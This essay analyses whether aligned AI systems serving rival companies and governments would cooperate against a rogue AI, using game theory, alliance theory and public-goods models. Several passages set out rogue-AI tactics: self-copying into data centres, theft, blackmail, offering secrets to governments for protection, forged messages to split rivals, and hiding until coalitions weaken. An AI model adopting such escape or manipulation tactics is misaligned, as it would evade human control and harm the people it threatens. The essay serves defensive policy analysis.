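# Would aligned AI systems that serve rivals act together against a rogue AI?

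## The question, and the concepts it needs

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of everyone entitled to direct it, and outside their control. People who worry about rogue AIs have often pictured one loose in an unprepared world. A more hopeful view is that if well-behaved systems of similar ability are already widely used when a rogue AI appears, people will have had time to repair software, monitor networks and put many AI systems to work on the human side.

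The most capable AI systems serve companies that compete for the same customers, and those companies answer to governments that compete over much more than customers. There is therefore no single defender against a rogue AI, though people who hope aligned AI systems will stop one usually imagine such a defender, as "humanity" or "the good AIs". The question is whether these systems, and the people who direct them, would act together against a rogue AI, or whether each would protect only its own interests. The question would remain even if alignment research succeeded, because what a perfectly obedient AI system does depends on what its owner tells it to do.

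### The defensive argument

The argument goes roughly like this. Some developers learn to build AI systems that do what they want. Before anyone less careful has systems as strong, these developers use theirs for defence: finding and fixing security holes, screening orders for dangerous DNA, and working out how to make the next generation safe. A rogue AI that turns up later finds few easy openings and faces far more AI systems working against it than for it, so it fails or never tries.

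The best-known version of the idea behind the last step comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources and aligned AI could use a matching one and gain about as much. If copying always works, shares of influence stay near where they started, so a rogue AI that begins with 1% of the world's resources should end up with about 1%.

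Suppose, though, that ten rivals hold the other ninety-nine in equal parts. Each can still copy the rogue AI's moves at its own scale, so the division may do little harm in a peaceful contest over investment and growth. It could do a lot of harm in a violent contest, because the rogue AI can fight its opponents one at a time or set them against each other. Some defensive moves, such as searching every large data centre on the same day, also require all ten to agree.

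Holden Karnofsky co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI developer Anthropic. His *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky 2022) asks what a developer on the verge of very powerful AI should do when rushing could cause a catastrophe and waiting could let someone less cautious get there first. He calls this the deployment problem. Part of his answer is "defensive deployment", which means putting AI systems to use quickly once they really are safe, so that dangerous ones have less room to operate. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors collectively have the power to contain the incautious ones, which depends on the cautious actors working together. Karnofsky sees some of the difficulty, and he suggests deals in which AI projects use their systems to monitor each other for signs of danger. But he groups actors by how cautious they are, and two equally cautious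 companies can still be bitter rivals.

Steven Byrnes asked in a 2022 essay what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems about as capable as people in all areas). He was less hopeful about the outcome, but he described the same basic contest, between controlled systems and out-of-control ones.

Gaps between defenders matter more if defence has to hold everywhere. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* proposes what it calls the single domain theorem, which says that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in even one domain (a field such as hacking or weapons development) that suffices for takeover. Something similar plausibly holds for owners. A rogue AI doesn't need to beat the best-guarded laboratory if the worst-guarded one has enough computing power for its purposes.

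### Who the defenders are

A *principal* is the company, state or person whose instructions and interests an AI system serves. An *intent-aligned* AI tries to do what its principal wants, but the definition doesn't require it to be kind to anyone else. *Incumbent systems* are the capable, aligned AI systems already in use when a rogue AI appears. *Loss of control* is an event in which an AI system's operators can no longer direct or stop it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites the researcher Zilan Qian's observation that Chinese writers alone have many definitions of loss of control. Two governments could therefore both promise to report every loss of control and mean different events.

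In late 2026, AI systems serve many principals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, US companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that the lag may reach nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

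Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Epoch AI put the best of these about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already reached. On December 3, it put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A downloaded copy that went rogue now would therefore probably face incumbent systems a few months ahead of it, which gives the defence a small but real advantage. That advantage disappears when the rogue AI starts inside a leading laboratory, and in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models of theirs had hacked third parties. Open weights also increase the number of principals, because each person who runs a copy is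 the principal of that copy, and the original developer cannot recall it.

The Center for American Progress describes two simultaneous races, one among the laboratories in each country's home market and one between Washington and Beijing. Governments can also overrule the companies. The same analysis describes what amounts to a secret licensing system for American frontier models, and export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks. A developer's systems can therefore have two principals who disagree, the company and its government. For example, an American company might want to warn a Chinese competitor about a dangerous intruder when its government forbids it.

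### Escaped or sent

Suppose a hospital network goes down and the intruder turns out to be a copy of a foreign company's model. The model is a rogue AI if it escaped the company's control. But if the company or its government sent it, it is an intent-aligned system serving a hostile principal, even though the two cases may look exactly the same on the hospital's servers.

The right response to an escaped system is nearly the opposite of the right response to one its owner sent. If the system escaped, its owner is the most useful ally available, because it has the logs, knows the model's habits and can say what the model had access to. The victim should call the owner at once and tell it a lot. If the owner sent the system, that call tells the attacker how well the attack is going, and the victim should consider the usual answers to an attack by a rival (retaliation, secrecy, a warning to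 allies). The choice between these responses depends on *attribution*, which means working out which system is behind an attack and whose it is. Mistakes in either direction can do great harm. A victim that treats an escape as an attack, for example, may strike the one party that could have helped.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes using the channel for loss of control, malfunctions and misuse by non-state actors, and leaving clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state to other means. An official would therefore need at least a guess about who or what caused an incident before deciding whether to use the channel.

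A guess about whether an AI is rogue or following orders will often be poor. It may be feasible to find out whose model it is, but if the model is open-weight, that reveals almost nothing about who was running it. Finding out who gave the orders, if anyone did, is harder, and the owner holds much of the evidence. Owners have reasons to keep quiet about losing control of an AI, and a strong reason to call a deliberate attack an accident.

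There are also cases in between. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* separates defence with the owner's approval from defence without it. Approval could be missing because the owner wants its AI to take over, or because the owner does not believe that its AI is a threat. Disbelief seems an easy position for rivals and honest sceptics alike to adopt, since the accusation comes from a competitor. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the worry that an owner will want a takeover: as self-improving, intent-aligned AGIs spread, someone will eventually tell theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. Without the owner's approval, a defender may lack legal permission to act. A police force can act only on its own state's territory, and if an army acts beyond its state's borders, the other side may take that as an act of war.

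### Four tasks

*Joint defence* against a rogue AI means working with rivals to detect it, report it, decide what to do, and act. Rivalry can disrupt each of these steps differently.

A rogue AI is harder to detect when each principal sees mainly its own servers. If it rents computing power from one company, steals passwords from a second and hides its files with a third, each company sees a fragment that looks like ordinary crime. To put the fragments together, the companies would have to show competitors their logs, which contain customers' secrets and hints about unreleased products. The mutual monitoring Karnofsky suggests would help, ideally using systems that pass on only what is relevant to the danger, though rivals would have to believe that these systems pass on nothing else.

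A company that spots a problem then has to tell the others, which often means admitting that one of its own models misbehaved or that a defence failed. The report also reveals what the company is able to detect. A company told that its best model is dangerous is likely to be suspicious if the warning comes from the rival that would gain most from the model's withdrawal, even when the warning is true.

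Decisions break down over who bears the losses. Switching off a class of models for a week may cost the market leader far more than the company in fifth place, so each can favour the remedy that hurts the other, and each knows this. States have a similar dispute. In a post that the Center for American Progress discusses at length, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked for a line between genuine security threats and mere technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies equally. Both requests are reasonable, but settling them during an emergency could use up the time available.

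Finally, action takes resources and access. Computing power used to hunt a rogue AI can't be used to earn money or train the next model, so a rival that contributes less gains an advantage. The search may extend to a competitor's data centre, where a private defender has few legal rights. Tools that can find and disable a rogue AI would probably also work quite well against a competitor's aligned one.

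The tasks also depend on each other, because a problem must be noticed before anyone can report it. If each of the four tasks had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, all four would succeed only about 40% of the time.

### Three simple games

Game theory has standard models for situations in which parties would gain from cooperating but may not do so. Three of them cover many of these situations. The payoffs below are made up, and higher numbers are better.

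In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. For example, two developers, A and B, might each have information about a rogue AI, but sharing it would also expose weaknesses in their own products. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 2 by withholding and 1 by sharing. So A withholds, B reasons the same way, and they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both sharing. Trust doesn't help, because A would withhold even if certain that B was going to share. Changing the payoffs does help, for instance through penalties or the prospect of many future dealings.

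An *assurance game* is a different problem. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here A and B must each choose whether to commit their computing power to a joint operation that works only if both take part.

| | B commits | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A holds back** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

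Now A wants to commit if B does (4 against 3) and to hold back if B holds back (2 against 0). Both committing and both holding back are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how likely each developer thinks the other is to commit. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will commit. Committing is worth 4*p* on average, and holding back is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so committing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two developers who both want the joint operation will therefore both hold back if each gives the other a 60% chance of committing.

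The third situation is a *public good*, something that protects everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. *Free-riding* means enjoying that protection without contributing. Suppose ten principals can each pay 3 towards a worldwide search for copies of a rogue AI, and each contribution is worth 1 to every principal, including the one who paid it. Each principal's payoff then depends on how many of the others pay.

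| | No others pay | Four others pay | All nine others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It pays** | −2 | 2 | 7 |
| **It does not pay** | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Not contributing is better by 2 in every column, so nobody contributes and everyone gets 0, although everyone would get 7 if all contributed. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, which also makes it harder to see who shirked. Even without an agreement, a principal with so much at stake that its own contribution is worth more than 3 to it will contribute whatever the others do, and the other nine will benefit without contributing.

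It is often unclear which game the parties are playing. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed the idea of pausing AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that the remark has an optimistic reading, in which Chinese cooperation could change the American calculation, and a pessimistic one, in which it would change nothing. These correspond roughly to the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the common picture of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wishes to slow down but feels forced to race. If some developers would rather race than slow down together, they value mutual restraint less than the first table assumes. Those developers may still want help against a rogue AI.

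### United or divided

A serious enough danger can change the game. If the rogue AI does damage worth 2 to both developers unless both share what they know, every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma above falls by 2, except those in the top left cell. If B shares, A now gets 3 by sharing and only 2 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by sharing and 0 by withholding. The dilemma has become an assurance game, and two developers with some confidence in each other will cooperate. If instead one developer's information is enough to stop the rogue AI, the damage comes only if both withhold. Then A wants to share if B withholds and to withhold if B shares. Each hopes that the other will expose its weaknesses, and they may both wait too long.

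The arithmetic alone does not show which of two competing predictions is right. The first is that the common danger unites rivals. The Center for American Progress, for example, argues that the United States and China can hold talks without trusting each other, as long as both understand how severe the risk is. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten that. On this view, we should expect rivals to cooperate more as the danger grows, and even the most hostile to warn each other.

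The other prediction is that the rivals stay divided despite the danger. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* endorses the view that an AGI in conflict with humans would make slow, hidden moves that set off no collective alarm, and that humans would be unlikely to form a unified force. If that is right, the first prediction fails, because rivals can unite against a danger only once they see that it threatens them all. Rivalry can hinder cooperation even when both sides discuss the risk openly. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the US-China dialogue on AI. Reuters reported that within a week China's cyberspace regulator warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks" and a blog with ties to state media attacked Anthropic, insisting that any limits on frontier AI apply equally to both countries' models.

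The answer could differ by task. Rivals might share warnings, which takes little effort, but refuse to open their data centres to a joint search. They might also unite late. If the rogue AI can copy itself, a month spent arguing over whose model it was could matter more than the eventual agreement.

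## Theory of states: does a common threat outweigh rivalry?

Scholars of international relations have long argued about when governments that distrust each other will join forces. Most of their theories start from *anarchy*, which in this field means that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or rescue them. States must therefore judge for themselves which dangers matter most, knowing that today's partner may be next year's enemy. Nobody designed these theories with a rogue AI in mind, and they fit the United States and China better than two companies that can take each other to court. The theories make fairly definite predictions, but those predictions conflict.

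### Ranking the threats

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will ally against the strongest state. In the 1980s, the political scientist Stephen Walt amended it with *balance-of-threat* theory, which predicts that states will ally against whichever state threatens them most. The threat depends on a state's aggregate power (total resources, such as population, wealth and technology), proximity, offensive capability (the means to attack) and perceived intentions. A newly escaped AI would be much weaker than any great power, so balance-of-power theory predicts no alliance against it, but Walt's theory allows for one.

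| Factor | Score for a rogue AI | What people would dispute early on |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Low at first, high if it spreads | How fast it can gain chips, money and human helpers |
| Proximity | High | Whether it has reached their own networks or only a rival's |
| Offensive capability | High in hacking, uncertain elsewhere | Whether it can do more than a criminal gang could |
| Perceived intentions | Hostile, if anyone can see them | Whether somebody sent it, and whether it has aims at all |

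A rogue AI running on a few thousand stolen or rented chips has less power than a small country. Governments should worry about how fast it could grow, which they can only forecast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an escaped system that copies itself into scattered data centres, steals money as North Korea's hackers do, and blackmails people who get in its way. To a government, the first week of this would look quite similar to ordinary cybercrime.

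The fourth factor causes the most trouble, because Walt's theory concerns *perceived* intentions and a rogue AI would have good reason to hide its own. It also may not be hostile in the usual sense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) stresses that an AI could harm people as a by-product, for example by using up resources that they need. If states take the AI's behaviour for a malfunction, they will see no enemy to ally against, and if they take it for a rival's weapon, Walt's theory predicts that they will ally against the rival.

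Even a government that judges the rogue AI correctly has to compare it with existing threats. A nuclear-armed rival with a large army and a record of hostility already scores high on nearly all of Walt's four factors. The theory predicts that the two states will combine only once the rogue AI becomes a greater threat to them than they are to each other. Walt gave the factors no fixed weights, so it is hard to predict when that would happen. Rendall and colleagues suspect that parts of the American technology industry inflate the threat from China, which would delay an alliance further. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies against Germany only after the German army had invaded Soviet territory.

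### When the ally gains more

Even if both governments see the threat, they may refuse to work together. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) challenged a school of thought that expected international institutions to help states cooperate despite anarchy. He objected that states care about *relative gains*, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes the central claim that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its part in it if it believes its partners gain more, even when its own gains are large. Its partners might later use the difference against it.

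Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is how much the state values the arrangement, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is 0, the state ignores what its rival gets. If k is 1, each unit by which the rival pulls ahead cancels one unit of the state's own gain. Grieco held that k is always above 0, even between allies. Lieshout applied the formula to a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60. With k at 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state joins by a narrow margin. Grieco's verbal argument implies that it would refuse, so the formula allows more cooperation than he seems to have intended.

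In an invented example, states A and B could run a joint defence against a rogue AI. Both think a serious attack is likely enough that the protection is worth 30 to each of them. B also gets an extra 10, for a total of 40, because working beside A's engineers teaches it things about A's models that will help it compete later. A's utility is 30 − 10k, where k is how heavily A weighs the gap between their gains relative to its own gain, so A joins if k is below 3.

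Now suppose A thinks the threat is only a tenth as likely. The protection is then worth 3 to each side, but B learns as much as before, so the gains are 3 and 13. A's utility is 3 − 10k, and A joins only if k is below 0.3. The gap is still 10 and A cares no more about it than before, but a moderately suspicious state, with k at 1, would have joined comfortably in the first case and refuses in the second.

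In the example, doubt about the threat blocks cooperation more than rivalry alone does. A joins if k is below the value of the protection divided by B's extra benefit, so a tenfold rise in B's extra benefit would lower that threshold as much as a tenfold fall in the perceived threat. But estimates of the threat probably vary more than the other numbers do. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, so most put the chance lower. Governments may differ as well. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything).

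The example also shows why A might discount B's warnings. B gets its extra 10 whether or not the rogue AI is dangerous, so it gains by exaggerating the danger. The party that is behind probably has the most to learn from joint work, so the leader, whose help matters most, has the strongest reason to hesitate. One remedy is for B to give A something worth 5, such as computing time or access to B's logs. Both then gain 8, and A joins whatever its k. Another remedy is to restrict what B's people can see, which shrinks B's extra 10.

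Lieshout's main objection is that Grieco compared the two partners' gains without asking what would happen to a state that refused to cooperate. A state may hate that its ally gains far more from an alliance against a common enemy, but it will still join if the alternative is its own certain destruction. That seems right, and it means that relative gains would hardly matter against an obvious and overwhelming rogue AI. But in the early weeks, when joint action would take the least effort, destruction would be far from certain, so relative gains could still matter.

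### Two states or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two parties, and even that they give a reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. The assurance game described earlier shows how. If A and B both commit, each gets 4. If A alone holds back, it gets 3 and B gets 0. Grieco's formula adds k times A's lead of 3, so holding back alone is worth 3 + 3k to A. Once k is above one-third, A does better by holding back whatever B does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

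A common threat gives A more reason to commit. If the rogue AI does damage *d* to both states unless both commit, holding back while B commits is worth 3 − *d* + 3k to A, so A will match B's commitment as long as k is below (1 + *d*)/3. Damage of 8 raises this limit from one-third to 3. So in this game the common threat outweighs rivalry if the damage is large enough compared with k, and if A believes in the damage and trusts B to commit.

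Snidal's more hopeful result is that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose A has three rivals, B, C and D, and compares its own gain with their average. A can make the bargain with B that yields 3 for A and 13 for B, while C and D get nothing. The rivals' average gain is then about 4.3, only 1.3 more than A's, so A joins if k is below 2.25 instead of 0.3. A falls behind B but moves ahead of C and D. If A refuses, B may make the same bargain with C.

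That reasoning weakens if C and D benefit without joining, as they probably would if A and B destroyed a rogue AI that threatened everyone. If C and D get the same protection, worth 3 each, the limit on k falls to 0.9, and it falls further if A and B also bear the costs. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods with many states. The summary rests on a master's dissertation, so it is weak evidence, but the logic looks sound for this case. Lieshout adds that small groups have an advantage because their members notice when someone fails to do their part.

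Around the same time, Robert Powell asked why a state should mind a rival's larger gain. In Powell's model, states want gains for themselves, and a rival's lead matters when the rival could turn it into force. A partner's extra gain is dangerous, and cooperation may collapse, if war would do little enough damage to be tempting, but if war would be too damaging to be a real option, the partner is merely richer. The dispute continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

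For AI, Powell's account fits the two governments better. There are only two AI superpowers, and Snidal himself makes an exception for cases where a few states matter most. AI also looks unusually easy to turn into military force. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberweapons that could wreck a country's infrastructure and systems that could find hidden nuclear submarines. If anything like that is feasible, a government has to consider how a rival could use next year what that rival learns this year.

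Whether a common threat outweighs rivalry depends on what the rivals would have to share. A list of network addresses that the rogue AI is using today has almost no military value a month later, but a tool that can break into a data centre and disable the models running there is a weapon. Powell's reasoning therefore suggests that rivals would exchange short-lived warnings fairly readily and resist joint operations. This roughly matches the split suggested by the four tasks of joint defence. Cooperation between companies looks more likely on both accounts, because there are many companies and they do not fight wars.

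Keohane and Martin (1995), who belong to the school that Grieco attacked, called the relative-gains question "muddled" and concluded only that institutions sometimes matter. They were answering John Mearsheimer, who had forecast that NATO would probably break up without a Soviet threat. If Mearsheimer's reasoning is right, an alliance held together by the threat of a rogue AI will weaken as soon as the danger seems to be passing. A rogue AI that can copy itself might only have to hide until the alliance weakens.

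### Leaving it to someone else

A state can believe in the danger, see that joint defence would benefit it, and still wait for others to act. Political scientists call this *buck-passing*. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) describes two motives for it. One is to avoid the burden of defence, which is ordinary free-riding. The other exists only among rivals, where a state may expect its relative position to improve while the others weaken each other.

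Before 1914, the European powers tied themselves to reckless allies and followed them into war, but before 1939 they passed the buck. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to what governments believed about attack and defence, and argue that these beliefs were wrong in both cases. Before 1914, governments thought attack had the advantage, so an ally left alone might collapse within weeks. In the 1930s, they thought defence had the advantage, so an ally could hold out by itself, and anyone who joined in would face a slow, expensive war.

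This is a problem for the hopeful argument that aligned incumbent systems will protect the world. The better the defence seems, the safer it looks to leave the work to somebody else. Governments that have heard for years that aligned AI systems are more numerous and more capable than any rogue may conclude that their rival's systems can stop one without their help. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, and a government that agrees should be less inclined to wait for others to act. But it might act too soon instead. If one member of a coalition bombs a data centre in a third country because it believes it can't wait, the other members may find themselves in a war they didn't choose.

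Kenneth Waltz, whose theory Christensen and Snyder were refining, argued that buck-passing should not arise when there are only two superpowers, since neither has anyone strong enough to pass the buck to. But Waltz was thinking of a world in which each superpower is the main threat to the other. If the United States and China faced a rogue AI, the threat would come from a third party, and each country could reasonably hope that the other would deal with it.

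States also fail to respond to threats for reasons that have little to do with strategy. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* uses the word *underbalancing* for cases in which states don't recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways". The book-length version traces underbalancing to four domestic conditions: whether leaders agree about the threat, whether they are united as a group, whether society is united, and how easily the government could fall. Divided states whose leaders face tight political constraints are the most prone to it. Schweller tested the theory on only a few cases, including Britain and France between the world wars, but a review by E-International Relations quotes Schweller's remark that even a cursory look at history turns up many important cases.

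The first condition would be the hardest to meet if the threat were a rogue AI. One part of a government might see an escaped model, another a foreign attack, and a third a software fault that a company is exaggerating to win a contract. Switching off data centres would anger voters and investors immediately, and they would never see the disaster it prevented. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They see one benefit in this complacency, which is that a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously is unlikely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. Such a government is also unlikely to have a plan for losing control of a superintelligence.

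### A separate deal

Unlike a flood, a rogue AI could negotiate with the states it threatens. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, who suggested that an AI trying to escape could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Gloor thought the best candidates would be governments with little to lose and a lot to gain.

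International relations theorists would call accepting such an offer *bandwagoning*, which means siding with the stronger or more threatening party instead of opposing it. People often explain bandwagoning by fear, but Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states also do it for gain, especially states that dislike the existing order and hope to share in the spoils when it breaks up. A government that expects to lose the AI race fits this description rather well, because the rogue AI might be the only source of frontier capability that export controls can't block.

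A government has a strong reason to distrust a rogue AI's promises of future rewards, since nothing obliges the AI to keep them once it no longer needs the government. Delaney makes the same point about states, arguing that a country on its way to overwhelming superiority can hardly bind itself in advance to respect others afterwards. But a rogue AI could also offer something immediately. On the first day, it could hand over a rival's stolen model or a list of holes in a rival's defences, and ask only that the government not look too closely at one rented server farm. A leader who thought the AI was still weak and could be dealt with later might accept without trusting it at all.

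An offer from the rogue AI can do harm even if everyone turns it down. In the assurance game, A commits only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. Suppose A would normally be 80% sure, but now sees a 20% chance that B has made a private arrangement with the rogue AI and so won't commit. A's confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and A holds back. The rogue AI could produce that result with a forged message. Rivals could partly protect themselves by agreeing beforehand to disclose any approach at once, so that silence about a known approach would be a warning sign. But disclosing an approach also reveals that the rogue AI thought that side worth approaching.

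Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. That is hard to dispute for a system that nobody could contain. But early rogue AIs may be much less capable, and a government might then see a rival's escaped model as an embarrassment for the rival and a source of secrets for itself. The danger that a government will make a separate deal with the rogue AI is greatest in this period, when the AI can offer something useful and doesn't yet look like a threat to that government.

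### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that rival states can already restrain each other through what they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that builds superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They argue that rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that a state that foresees this will not try.

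The second half of that reasoning is the strongest statement in this literature of a common interest against rogue AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to come from AI systems that do AI research without people. If 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and today's safeguards would probably fail along the way. They think doing this at full speed would likely lead to a loss of control, and that there may be no second chance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the premises of people who want to race. If superintelligence could defeat the armies of the great powers, as those people believe, an escaped superintelligence could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that these premises make the race itself an assurance game,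 which they call a trust dilemma.

The sabotage would start quietly, with spies reading a developer's internal messages, then hackers or bribed insiders spoiling training runs in ways that look like ordinary bad luck. If that failed, states would move to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is obeying the rules.

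Critics doubt that the threat would work. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers an American project and estimates the probability of each of three steps in the argument: China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%), China then delays the project by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

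The second step has drawn the most objections. Nuclear deterrence concerns an unmistakable event, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, so the leader can add chips and lengthen training runs without giving its rival a clear moment to strike. Delaney's partial answer is that vague threats also deter. Russia doesn't know which intrusion would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, and it would presumably intrude more if it knew that none would. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looks like harmless research, and they doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. But they allow that a visible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might change a government's mind.

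Whether or not MAIM would prevent a race, its threat of sabotage could do real harm to joint defence after an AI has escaped. Under MAIM, a state that loses control of an AI has given its rivals exactly the justification for an attack that the doctrine describes. Its government would be tempted to say nothing and try to recapture the system itself, just when a warning would be most useful to everyone else. Covert sabotage also makes it harder to work out why a model is behaving strangely. Its developer cannot easily tell whether the training went wrong or a foreign agency tampered with it, and a rogue AI could encourage the second explanation. The advice not to fortify data centres could also leave openings for a rogue AI. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see in and, if necessary, break in.

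A foreign agency that has spent years learning how to shut down an American data centre might be able to do it when the Americans no longer can. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would make such a shutdown something both sides had agreed to beforehand rather than an attack. But each government would have to give its main rival a way to turn off its best AI systems, and trust the rival to use it only in an emergency.

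## Theory of shared defence: who pays, and when nobody acts

Who pays for a shared defence, and how often nobody does, depends on how the separate efforts combine. The earlier example of ten principals paying for a worldwide search assumed that contributions add up, so the tenth payment did as much good as the first. Much protection doesn't work that way. If nine companies lock their data centres and the tenth leaves its own unlocked, the nine have gained little protection. If one company finds where a rogue AI is hiding, the other nine companies' searches turn out to be unnecessary.

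### Sums, minimums and maximums

The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguishes the usual way of combining efforts, which is to add them, from two others. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n parties, and G is the protection they all get.

| Case | Protection | Closest task against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Suppressing it over months |
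| Weakest link | G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Patching software and guarding computing power |
| Best shot | G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Finding it |

The third column is approximate. Patching and guarding are close to the weakest-link case because a rogue AI can choose where to break in. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of contests, describes the strictest version, in which the defender must secure every vulnerability and the attacker needs only one. But a firm with a few old chips can probably leave them unguarded without endangering anyone else.

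Finding the rogue AI is close to a best-shot task, because one finder is enough if it tells the others and they believe it. If the evidence is scattered across several companies' logs, success depends on their combined efforts. Suppression means deleting copies, closing stolen accounts and rebuilding damaged systems, and more defenders can get more of it done. But destroying the last copy is a weakest-link task again, because a single country that refuses to search can give the rogue AI a refuge. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies Hirshleifer's cases to AI safety in general and compares the weakest-link part to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country where an outbreak could start.

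Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works out who contributes in each case when the parties choose separately. Each party compares what the protection is worth to it with the cost of its own effort. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the defence failing is e^(−G), that a unit of effort costs 1, and that success is worth 20 to developer A, 10 to B and 5 to C. One more unit of protection is worth the value a party places on success times the current chance of failure, so A wants to add protection until that chance falls to 1 in 20. B would stop at 1 in 10 and C at 1 in 5.

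When protection depends on total effort, A therefore makes all the effort and lowers the chance of failure to 5%. B and C contribute nothing because they already have more protection than they would have provided themselves. If the three had maximised their joint benefit, worth 35, they would have lowered the chance of failure further, to 1 in 35, or about 3%.

When protection depends on the weakest link, A gains nothing by doing more than C, so C sets the level of effort. The chance of failure is then 20% at best, compared with about 9% at the joint optimum. Lower levels of effort are also stable, including none at all. Nobody can free-ride, because a party that shirks lowers its own protection too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free-riding in this case. But the least worried party determines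 how safe everyone is, and adding parties makes it more likely that one of them will be very unworried.

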